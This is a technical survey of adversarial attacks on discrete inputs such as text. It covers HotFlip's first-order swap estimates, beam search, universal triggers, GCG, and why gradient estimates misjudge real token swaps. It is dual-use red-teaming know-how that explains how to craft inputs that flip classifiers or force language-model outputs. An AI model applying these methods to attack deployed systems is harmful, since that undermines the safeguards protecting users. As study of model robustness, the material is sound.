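# Gradient relaxation and combinatorial search in attacks on discrete inputs

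## Discrete inputs and the attacker's search problem

An adversarial attack changes the input of a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer, or one that the attacker has picked. The best-known methods come from work on images and rely on gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast its value changes as each input number changes slightly. Text, program code, web addresses and many database records consist of symbols, which cannot change slightly and can only be replaced. Attacks on such discrete inputs are older than the image attacks. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces them to 2004 and the emails that spammers wrote to fool early filters. Some attackers now relax the choice of symbol into a continuous quantity, run gradient descent on it and convert the result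 back into symbols. Others search among real replacements and keep those that help. Many current methods combine the two approaches.

One film review calls "Enigma" a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and a sentiment classifier correctly marks it as negative. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed the classifier's answer by replacing "good" with "terrific". Swapped words had to be close in meaning by a numerical measure and belong to the same part of speech, and common function words could not be swapped. Under these conditions, one or two swaps changed the classifier's answer for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

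Single-word changes that flip a classifier's label are common when the change need not preserve meaning. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers built on the language model BERT by trying each of about 30,000 vocabulary words at every position of each sentence. The label changed at some position for 9.1% of sentence-word pairs in news articles and 16.2% in film reviews. The top 0.1% of words could each flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) reports that this 0.1% accounts for almost half of all flips, which seems to misread the measurement. Thirty words cannot account for half of the flips when the average word flips 16.2% of the reviews.

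An image leaves the attacker far more room for small changes than text does. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) limits the pixel intensities of any altered image to the 8-bit range, 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method, as Carlini and Wagner describe it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), computes one gradient to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers the attacker's loss. It then shifts all pixels at once by an amount too small to notice. Stored pixels are discrete too, but their 256 levels are ordered, and neighbouring levels look alike. A vocabulary has no such order, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may have nothing in common.

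Attacks on text were less effective than attacks on images. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, noted that image attacks could reduce accuracy to zero on almost all vision tasks, while a leading word-replacement attack on BERT reduced its accuracy on a news dataset from 94.2% to 10.6%.

### The problem in symbols

Let the input be a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n$ positions, each holding one symbol from an alphabet $V$. For a language model the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing the symbol at one position with another is a swap, or flip. The attacker may make at most $m$ swaps and wants to lower a number $L$, the attack loss:

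$$\min_{x' \in V^n} L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}| \le m$$

The attack loss translates the attacker's goal into a quantity that a computer can compare across candidates. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues use the margin loss

$$L(x') = \max\left(\phi_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k(x') + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, $y$ is the correct class and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. Suppose a review scores 4.0 for "negative" and 1.5 for "positive", with $\kappa = 1$. The loss is 3.5. If a swap brings the scores to 2.0 and 3.2, the loss is zero and the classifier errs by more than the margin. Some papers write the same problem with the opposite sign. Ebrahimi and colleagues raise the model's own training loss, and Lei and colleagues raise the probability of a target label; a minus sign turns either into an attack loss to lower.

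Attackers often narrow the choice further, for instance to synonyms, so that each position has its own short list of permitted symbols. In work on language models, the attacker often searches instead for a trigger, which *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) defines as a short string at a fixed place in one or several texts that has to lower the summed loss over all of them. The surrounding text doesn't change, and every position of the trigger is free, so $m = n$.

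### One-hot vectors and embeddings

A neural network computes with real numbers, so it first converts each symbol into a vector called its embedding. For symbol number $a$, the program looks up row $a$ of a table $E$ with $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns. This lookup has no derivative with respect to $a$, because the table has no rows between, say, row 7 and row 8.

The same step can take the form of a multiplication. Write the symbol as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen symbol and 0 elsewhere. Take a vocabulary of three symbols with the embeddings (0.2, 1.0), (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.4). The one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) times this table is zero times the first row, plus one times the second, plus zero times the third, which is (−0.5, 0.3): exactly what the lookup returns. But the multiplication also accepts weights that no lookup could handle. The vector (0, 0.9, 0.1) gives (−0.36, 0.23), a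 point a little way from the second symbol towards the third. Guo and colleagues write the general rule for a vector of weights $\pi$ as

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \pi_j \, e(j)$$

where $e(j)$ is the embedding of symbol $j$.

This makes a gradient available. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at that position is $E g_i$, which has one entry for each symbol in the vocabulary. The entry for symbol $b$ is the dot product of $e(b)$ and $g_i$, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a little of $b$ enters the mixture. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradients for all positions.

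An attacker who has to submit text cannot use the mixtures. Early work by Miyato and colleagues added noise to word embeddings, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) objects that this changes the embeddings but not the original sentence. So the gradient describes how the loss behaves around the current text, at points that correspond to no other text. The same problem arises with binary features, such as those recording which functions a program calls, because the model can process a value of 0.3 but a real program either calls a function or does not.

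### How large the search is

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{90}$. Changing one token in a given sequence produces only 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, alternatives, but changing two tokens at once produces about 195 billion.

Restricting the attacker to synonyms reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the length of the text. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts for $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each. For 20 words with 15 substitutes each, the count is about $10^{24}$.

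Checking every single-word swap by brute force is feasible but slow. Xu and colleagues needed 197 hours on one graphics processor to run their check on the news data and 115 hours on the film reviews. An average news item has 43 words, which allow about 1.3 million swaps, and took 720 seconds to check. At that rate, checking every pair of swaps in the same item would take about 14 years.

Because combining swaps gives far more candidates than a single swap does, most methods make only one or a few swaps at a time. They differ mainly in how they choose which of the several hundred thousand neighbours to evaluate.

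### Why no general shortcut exists

A large search space can still be easy to search. Sorting a list of 100 names means finding one order among more than $10^{150}$, and a computer does it almost instantly by exploiting the problem's structure. Lei and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem has no such structure in general, because it is NP-hard for an arbitrary classifier. An algorithm that solved every instance in time polynomial in the input length would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

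Lei and colleagues start their proof from subset sum, a standard hard problem, and turn it into an attack. In subset sum, we are given the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a target $W$, and must decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $W$.

1. Position $i$ starts with a symbol whose embedding is $(s_i, 0, \dots, 0)$.
2. Its only replacement has the zero vector as its embedding. Keeping the symbol counts the number in, and swapping it leaves the number out.
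3. The model adds up all the embeddings, and the attack loss is the squared distance from the sum to $(W, 0, \dots, 0)$.

The lowest possible loss is zero exactly when some subset adds up to $W$, so whoever can always find the best attack can also solve subset sum. (The printed proof has "arg max" at the step where a best approximation calls for a minimum.)

With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 9, an attacker who must keep or drop each number whole can do no better than a loss of 1, for example by keeping only the 8. An attacker who could keep fractions would take the 8 and a fifth of the 5 and reach a loss of zero. The loss in this construction is convex, and gradient descent could easily minimize it if the inputs were continuous, so the difficulty comes entirely from not being able to keep fractions.

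The result concerns the worst case over all classifiers, and the proof uses an artificial one. The construction does not limit the number of swaps, though it needs only one possible replacement per position. Subset sum is also hard only when the numbers may have many digits; with numbers of bounded size, a table of reachable sums solves it quickly. An attacker can therefore learn little from the proof about a given trained network. Xu's counts suggest that in practice there can be many solutions once the attacker no longer tries to preserve meaning.

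Lei and colleagues also show which assumptions make the problem easy. If the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current input, each position contributes independently. The attacker can then solve the problem in polynomial time by picking the best replacement at each position and then the best $m$ positions. This approximation leaves out how swaps affect each other and any curvature in the loss. For two simplified types of text classifier, they prove a weaker guarantee for greedy search. The guarantee relies on a property called submodularity.

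### What the attacker can see

The methods open to an attacker depend on what the target reveals, as Ben-Tov and Sharif stress in their definition of the problem.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, so every method is available. The attacker can estimate the effect of swaps from a gradient, optimise a mixture of symbols, or use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then run the model on each, as in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack on language models.

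Many services return only outputs. If these include scores, such as class probabilities, the attacker can still calculate any candidate's attack loss by submitting it to the target. Each such evaluation of a candidate is a query. The algorithms that Yoo and colleagues compare all use the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Greedy search keeps the best candidate at each step and beam search keeps several, while genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation maintain a population of candidates and combine them.

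With labels alone, the attacker can't tell whether a swap has brought the text closer to being misclassified. A swap that cuts the model's confidence from 99% to 51% returns the same label as one that does nothing. Attackers get round this by doing the optimisation before they query the target. Guo and colleagues optimise a distribution over texts on a model of their own, then draw samples from it and submit them to the target, which only has to return a label. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who uses the model's gradients to find the words that change the label of the most sentences, then passes the list to outsiders. Their attack uses 50 such words, and the outsiders only have to try them and check whether the label changes.

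### Success and cost

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker meets the goal. The goal is a wrong label when the target is a classifier, and can be a specific output when the target is a language model. Searching for an input that makes a language model produce a specific output is called token forcing.

Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same swaps to choose from. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search on the same BERT classifier and set of restaurant and business reviews, using three sources of substitute words, each with its own checks on meaning and grammar. The success rate was 39.5% with one source, 63.2% with another and 93.2% with the most permissive. The definition of an attempt also varies. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of sentences the model originally classified correctly, and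 they count a changed classification as a success only if a separate model rates the old and new sentences as sufficiently similar.

The work an attack requires can be measured in several ways. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for running time, a measure that suits attackers who only submit candidates. In the three runs just described, the greedy search needed 810, 1,480 and 3,668 queries. Query counts leave out the backward passes that gradient methods also need, so comparisons across families of attacks more often use floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations in all the passes. The number of queries matters most against a remote service, which may charge for requests or limit them.

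| Family of methods | Access to the target | What the method evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Swap estimates from the gradient (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Gradients | The current input; the effects of all single swaps are estimates |
| Continuous relaxation (Guo and colleagues) | Gradients | Weighted mixtures of symbols, and real symbols at the end |
| Greedy coordinate methods (GCG) | Gradients and scores | The current input, then each real swap on a shortlist |
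| Greedy, beam, genetic and particle swarm search | Scores | Real candidates only |
| Transfer from another model | Labels | Finished candidates, which the attacker optimised on the other model |

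## Estimating the effect of a swap from the gradient

The simplest way to predict a swap's effect from the gradient is to assume that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new symbol. This assumption gives a first-order estimate for every possible swap, and Ebrahimi and colleagues based HotFlip on it.

Before HotFlip, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the gradient more crudely in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Their film-review classifier represented each word by an embedding of 128 numbers. For a given word, they used the gradient to work out whether each number should rise or fall to lower the score of the correct class. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose embedding differed from the current one in the most similar pattern of rises and falls. They compared only the signs of the changes,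 so a tiny move in the right direction counted as much as a large one, whereas HotFlip also takes the sizes into account. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 reviews it had trained on. The method is a saliency attack, a type of attack that ranks input features by the model's derivatives. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), this type also includes attacks on malware detectors.

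### Deriving the estimate

Suppose position $i$ holds symbol $a$ and the attacker is considering symbol $b$. Imagine the embedding at that position moving in a straight line from $e(a)$ to $e(b)$ while the rest of the text stays fixed. With $d = e(b) - e(a)$ and $t$ running from 0 to 1, the exact change in the attack loss is

$$L(b) - L(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla L\big(e(a) + t\,d\big)^\top d \;\, dt$$

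The attacker has computed the gradient only at the starting point, where it equals $g_i$. Using $g_i$ for the whole journey gives the first-order estimate:

$$\widehat{\Delta L}_i(a \to b) = g_i^\top \big(e(b) - e(a)\big)$$

A negative value predicts that the swap will lower the attack loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues reach the same quantity through one-hot vectors. A flip from $a$ to $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$, so the estimate is the derivative for $b$ minus the derivative for $a$:

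$$\widehat{\Delta L}_i(a \to b) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The two forms agree because the derivative for each symbol is the dot product of its embedding with $g_i$. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues look for the largest value because they want to raise the model's training loss, whereas an attacker who wants to lower an attack loss looks for the smallest.

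A very small example shows the calculation. There is one position and there are three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3. The attack loss is

$$L(e) = -e + 0.4e^2$$

and the current token is $a$. The derivative is $-1 + 0.8e$, which equals −1 at $e = 0$. The estimate for $b$ is −1 × (1 − 0) = −1, and the estimate for $c$ is −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. The attacker therefore picks $c$, although the true loss moves from 0 to 0.6 with $c$ and to −0.6 with $b$.

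### Scoring every swap with one backward pass

One backward pass computes these derivatives for every symbol at every position. The estimated effect of any single swap is the derivative for the new symbol minus the derivative for the current symbol at that position.

The subtraction does not change the order of candidates at a single position. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting misleading documents in the collections that language models consult, omits it and ranks candidate tokens by the dot product alone. An attacker who compares swaps at different positions needs the subtraction because each position has its own starting value.

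Estimating the effects of swaps from the gradient takes far less computation than evaluating every swap exactly. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, exact evaluation takes about 640,000 forward passes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the gradient of a single number, such as a loss, takes less than six times as much computation as the number itself, and typically two to three times as much. Computing the gradient also takes more memory, because the program has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

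The dot products add little computation. In a model with 7 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, scoring all 640,000 swaps takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while one forward pass over the 20 tokens takes roughly 140 billion. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, likewise found that this brute-force scoring took less computation than a forward pass in every model they considered.

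### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip first targeted models that read text character by character, where an attacker may want to add or drop a letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues express both operations as sequences of character flips. Their model stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol, so adding or dropping a letter shifts only the later letters in the same word.

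To turn "cat" into "cart", the attacker flips the third slot from "t" to "r" and the fourth from padding to "t". Deleting the "r" reverses both flips. The estimated effect of an insertion or deletion is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

A sum over many flips tends to be larger than a single estimate, which would favour insertions near the start of long words. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of a vector that contains $N$ flips. An insertion with two flips and a summed estimate of −3 scores −1.5, slightly better than a single flip with an estimate of −2, which scores −1.41. The correction may not matter much. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two ways of normalising when they applied the method to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, and found that neither had much effect.

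### Combining flips by beam search

One flip is often not enough, and the best first flip need not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore keeps several partly altered texts at once, in a beam search:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on each text in the beam.
2. Estimate the effect of every further change to each text.
3. Add each estimate to the estimates of the changes already made to that text.
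4. Keep the texts with the best totals, as many as the beam holds, and repeat until the classifier errs or the budget runs out.

For three changes $c_1, c_2, c_3$ that lead from the original text $x_0$ through $x_1$ and $x_2$, the total is

$$\widehat{\Delta L}(c_1 \mid x_0) + \widehat{\Delta L}(c_2 \mid x_1) + \widehat{\Delta L}(c_3 \mid x_2)$$

The search recomputes the gradient after each change, so each estimate reflects the earlier flips. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the model on every possible change at every step would take about 3.8 million forward passes.

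This total uses only estimates, even though the forward passes compute the true loss of each text in the beam. In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ranked texts by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next change, and the search performed better. With this ranking, errors from earlier steps don't accumulate in the score.

### How well HotFlip worked

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a recurrent network that sorts news items into four topics. They allowed a change only if it produced a word outside the model's vocabulary, so that the attacker misspelled words instead of turning them into other real words. In one item, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

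With a beam size of 10 and changes limited to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. When success required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of its changes were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. A greedy search was less effective, especially when success required high confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the altered ones.

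HotFlip outperformed a method without gradients, which submitted random character changes to the classifier and built up an attack greedily from the outputs. This comparison shows that choosing changes with the gradient works better than choosing them at random, but not how HotFlip compares with the more computationally intensive search that the estimate replaced, which evaluates every swap exactly.

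The method's speed also made it practical to generate attacks while training a classifier. To do this, Ebrahimi and colleagues dropped the beam search and applied the best-scoring flips from one backward pass all at once. This training lowered the success rate of the beam-search attack from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the embeddings lowered it to 87.43%.

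In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip independently on a network that labels online comments as toxic, and counted the flips needed to change the label. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many flips, so they also gave averages for the rest. They added a slower variant, HotFlip+, which uses the gradient estimates to narrow down the flips and then runs the model on many of those that remain.

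| Method | Flips, all comments | Flips, without repeated profanities | Time per attack (beam of 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

For most comments, a wider beam barely reduced the number of flips needed, because about two were enough anyway. It helped more on the hard ones, but widening the beam from 5 to 10 doubled the time and saved only a tenth of a flip. Checking candidates with the model saved more flips. Gil and colleagues introduced HotFlip+, which adds this check, because the gradient's estimate of the best flip "is not guaranteed to be correct".

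The translation experiments give a direct but rough measure of the estimate's accuracy. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one character in every word of each German test sentence, choosing the flip predicted to raise the model's loss most, and compared the predicted rise with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order. Both quantities are sums over a whole sentence, and long sentences may well score high on both, which would raise the correlation. The comparison also includes only the flips the estimate ranked first, so it cannot show how often a lower-ranked flip would have raised the loss more.

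The gradient helped more when the attacker had more options to choose from. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the damage in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference, so lower values mean a stronger attack. On French text, flips chosen with the gradient lowered the score to 4.27, compared with 6.98 for random flips. When the attacker could only exchange neighbouring characters within a German word, random choices did slightly better, at 4.74 against 4.94. For an exchange, the attacker chooses only the position, not a new character.

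### One trigger for many texts

HotFlip finds a separate set of changes for each text. Wallace and colleagues searched for a universal trigger, a sequence of tokens that causes the same error when placed before any text from a dataset. An attacker needs access to the model only while searching for the trigger, and can then share it with others.

The first-order estimate extends to this problem easily. A swap within the trigger changes the embedding by the same amount, $e(b) - e(a)$, in every text, while the gradient differs from text to text. For a batch of $K$ texts with gradients $g_i^{(1)}, \dots, g_i^{(K)}$ at trigger position $i$, the average estimate is

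$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_i^{(k)\top}\big(e(b) - e(a)\big) = \bar{g}_i^{\,\top}\big(e(b) - e(a)\big)$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gradient. The attacker can average the gradients first and then score the vocabulary only once, however large the batch.

Wallace and colleagues began with a trigger that repeated the word "the" and worked through its positions from left to right. At each position they took the candidates with the best estimates, for instance 20, ran the model on the batch with each one in place, and kept those with the lowest actual loss. They report that checking several candidates instead of trusting the top estimate "greatly improves results", but that a wider beam made little or no difference for classifiers. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and moving to the nearest real embedding, but this converged more slowly.

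On film reviews, they excluded words that express sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. A three-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

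A second experiment used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using gradients averaged over two models and did not use the third in the search. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from around 90% to 0.5% or less in all three models. On contradiction pairs, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

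Much of the attack's success on SNLI comes from the dataset. Of all the words in the second sentences, "nobody" is the most strongly associated statistically with the contradiction label, and the models had learned this association. Wallace and colleagues could therefore find triggers by counting words, without any gradient. Placing "no" in front of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, compared with 0.15% for "nobody".

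### Later uses of the estimate

Later papers use the formula for quite different purposes. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) generates training examples of requests that a dialogue system should decline because they fall outside its tasks. It replaces the most important word of a valid request with a word of different meaning, chosen from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest estimated loss for the original label. It then runs the classifier and keeps the new sentence only if the label has not changed. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to find the token replacements in a model's written reasoning that would most harm a second model trained on that reasoning without permission.

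The name HotFlip also covers different procedures. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a paper on attacks against search systems, uses it to mean picking one position at random and testing the gradient's top candidates there. If no candidate at any position helps, the search keeps repeating the same tests. Plain HotFlip makes the swap with the best estimated effect without testing it. Ben-Tov and Sharif trace GCG to plain HotFlip through several refinements, but in their 2026 comparison of 14 methods, plain HotFlip came last, significantly behind all the others.

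## Why the gradient misjudges real swaps

In the three-token example, the first-order estimate predicts a change of −3 for token $c$ and −1 for token $b$, so the attacker picks $c$. The true changes are +0.6 for $c$ and −0.6 for $b$, and $c$ is the only swap that makes the attack worse.

The slope of the loss is −1 only at token $a$. It rises to zero at an embedding of 1.25, where the loss is lowest, and to +1.4 at token $c$. The estimate is only 0.4 too low for token $b$, which is at 1, just short of the minimum, but 3.6 too low for token $c$, which is at 3, far beyond it.

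### Distant tokens

The exact change in the loss is the integral of the slope along the line from $e(a)$ to $e(b)$. Subtracting the first-order estimate from it leaves the error, which mathematicians call the Taylor remainder:

$$R = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla L(e(a) + t\,d) - \nabla L(e(a))\big]^\top d \;\, dt$$

where $d = e(b) - e(a)$ as before. The error is zero if the gradient stays the same along the whole line. Suppose instead that the gradient can change by at most $M$ per unit of distance. After a fraction $t$ of the journey it then differs from the starting gradient by at most $M t \lVert d \rVert$, and

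$$|R| \le \int_0^1 M t\, \lVert d \rVert^2 \, dt = \frac{M}{2} \lVert d \rVert^2$$

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses this bound for flips of binary and categorical variables. The error can grow in proportion to the curvature $M$ and the square of the distance. In the example, the curvature is 0.8 everywhere, and the errors equal the bound: 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 for $b$ and 0.4 × 3² = 3.6 for $c$. Token $c$ is three times as far away as $b$, so its error is nine times as large.

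The bound also gives a distance within which the attacker can rely on a predicted fall. If $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the negative gradient, the predicted fall is $\lVert g_i \rVert \lVert d \rVert \cos\theta$. The loss is certain to fall when this exceeds the largest possible error, which means

$$\lVert d \rVert < \frac{2 \lVert g_i \rVert \cos\theta}{M}$$

In the example, this distance is 2 × 1 / 0.8 = 2.5, so $b$ is within it but $c$ is not. A swap beyond this distance may still help, but the gradient no longer guarantees it.

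The distance has to be measured between embeddings. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a bound based on their distance is the same for every swap at a position and can't separate near tokens from far ones. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make language models behave erratically, also attributes poor estimates to the distance between tokens. It distinguishes methods that compute the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors from those that compute it with respect to embeddings. Both give the same estimate, so this choice alone can't make it more accurate.

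Grathwohl and colleagues wanted the bound for a different task, drawing random samples from a probability distribution over discrete data. Their sampler uses the gradient to propose a flip, then computes the exact probability of the new state and accepts or rejects it. An earlier sampler computes the exact effect of every possible flip before it proposes one. They prove that their own is, roughly, at least

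$$c = e^{-\frac{1}{2} M D^2}$$

times as efficient per step, where $D$ is the largest distance of any proposed move. They apply the result to an Ising model, a grid of binary variables that each interact with their neighbours. With an interaction strength of 0.1, $M$ is at most 0.8. A flip has length 1, so $c$ is 0.67 however large the grid. With the same curvature and moves of length 3, $c$ would be only 0.03.

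### Long steps in the wrong direction

The predicted fall in loss is the product of the gradient's length, the step's length and the cosine of the angle between them. The gradient is the same for all candidates at a given position, so a token can rank high because it lies in the right direction or simply because it is far from the current token. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's ranking mixes up the two. They plot three candidate tokens on a contour map of the loss. The dot product ranks one of them first because its step is long, even though it lies well off the direction of steepest descent.

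In an example with two-dimensional embeddings, the negative gradient is (1, 0) and the curvature is 0.8 in every direction. One candidate requires the step (1, 0), exactly along the negative gradient, and another requires (2, 2), which is 45 degrees off.

| Step | Angle to negative gradient | Predicted change | Error | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 45° | −2 | 3.2 | +1.2 |

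Half of the second step's squared length comes from movement perpendicular to the gradient, which contributes nothing to the predicted fall but adds to the error. We can't tell from the geometry how often this happens in a real vocabulary.

Ranking by angle alone would not solve the problem either. In the three-token example, $b$ and $c$ lie in the same direction from $a$, so they would tie.

### Swaps that change each other's effect

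Changing "really good" to "not good" makes a review more negative, and so does changing it to "really bad". Making both changes produces "not bad", which is mildly positive. An estimate that adds the effects of the two swaps will miss this even if it gets each of them right.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether the attacker has made each of two swaps, and let the attack loss be

$$L(x_1, x_2) = -x_1 - x_2 + 3x_1 x_2$$

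Starting from (0, 0), the gradient predicts a change of −1 for each swap, which is exactly right if the attacker makes only one. The two predictions add up to −2, but the true change from making both swaps is +1, because the last term is zero until the attacker has made both.

The Ising model's formula is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so the gradient estimate for a single flip is exact. The general bound is far too pessimistic here, since it allows an error of up to 0.4. But flipping two neighbouring variables at once does produce an error, which is 0.2 when the interaction strength is 0.1.

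Grathwohl and colleagues expect the estimate to become less accurate as more variables change at once. They still tried drawing three or five flips from the same gradient, with an exact check before accepting the result. On a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple network of binary units, this converged faster than single flips. Combining swaps from one gradient can therefore help if the program then checks the combination.

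Recomputing the gradient after each flip, as HotFlip does, limits the problem but doesn't help with swaps that work only as a pair. If all the signs in the formula above are reversed, each swap alone raises the loss by 1, while both together lower it by 1. An attacker who accepts only improving single swaps will never find the pair, even if they evaluate every swap exactly.

### The space between tokens

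During ordinary training, a language model receives only the embeddings of real tokens. Training adjusts the weights using the loss at these points, but does not directly control how the loss behaves between them, which is what the gradient describes. Grathwohl and colleagues note that many different continuous functions can correspond to one discrete distribution. Similarly, many continuous functions can match the same attack loss at real tokens.

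Take the loss from the three-token example and add a term that is zero at all three tokens:

$$\tilde{L}(e) = -e + 0.4e^2 + 0.5\,e(e-1)(e-3)$$

This function has the same values as before at embeddings 0, 1 and 3, so nobody could detect the difference by submitting text. Its slope at $a$ is +0.5 instead of −1. The estimates become +0.5 for $b$ and +1.5 for $c$, so the attacker now keeps $a$, although swapping to $b$ would still lower the loss by 0.6.

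Someone who writes down a probability model can choose among the equivalent formulas, and Grathwohl and colleagues recommend the one with the smallest $M$. But an attacker must use the function that training produced. That function probably isn't arbitrary between tokens, since the same weights handle many tokens with similar embeddings, but it need not be close to linear.

A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its gradients point to the first token of the text. HotFlip then typically flipped that token first. One flip changed the label of 31.7% of the texts on the original classifier, while 31.4% needed two flips on the altered one. In another version, the gradients pointed to stop words (common function words such as "the"), and HotFlip tried to replace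 all of these before the words that mattered.

### An exact gradient and its price

There is a way to set up the problem so that the gradient gives the true effect of every swap. Suppose the attacker draws the token at one position at random, choosing token $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, and tries to lower the expected loss:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \pi_j\, L(j)$$

This function is linear in the probabilities, and its derivative with respect to $\pi_j$ is $L(j)$. Moving a little probability from $a$ to $j$ changes the expected loss at the rate $L(j) - L(a)$, which equals the true change in loss from replacing $a$ with $j$. In the example, the rate is +0.6 for $c$ and −0.6 for $b$.

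The ordinary gradient describes the loss of a weighted mixture of embeddings, which is easy to confuse with the expected loss of a randomly drawn token. With a weight of 0.9 on $a$ and 0.1 on $c$, the mixed embedding is 0.3 and its loss is −0.264, lower than the loss of 0 for $a$ alone. Drawing $a$ with probability 0.9 and $c$ with probability 0.1 instead gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06. The mixture has a low loss at a point where no token lies, so converting it back into a token can lose the gain.

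Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, write the exact gradient for probabilities that come from adjustable scores $\theta$ through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k \sum_{i} \pi_i \big(L(k) - L(i)\big)$$

Every term of the exact gradient contains a difference between two true losses, so computing the gradient requires the loss of every token. Liu and colleagues say this takes too much computation in many applications. For one position and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it takes 32,000 forward passes, so following the exact gradient requires no less computation than trying every token. The gradient can be estimated from a few randomly drawn tokens, and the estimate is correct on average, but it tends to vary too much from draw to draw.

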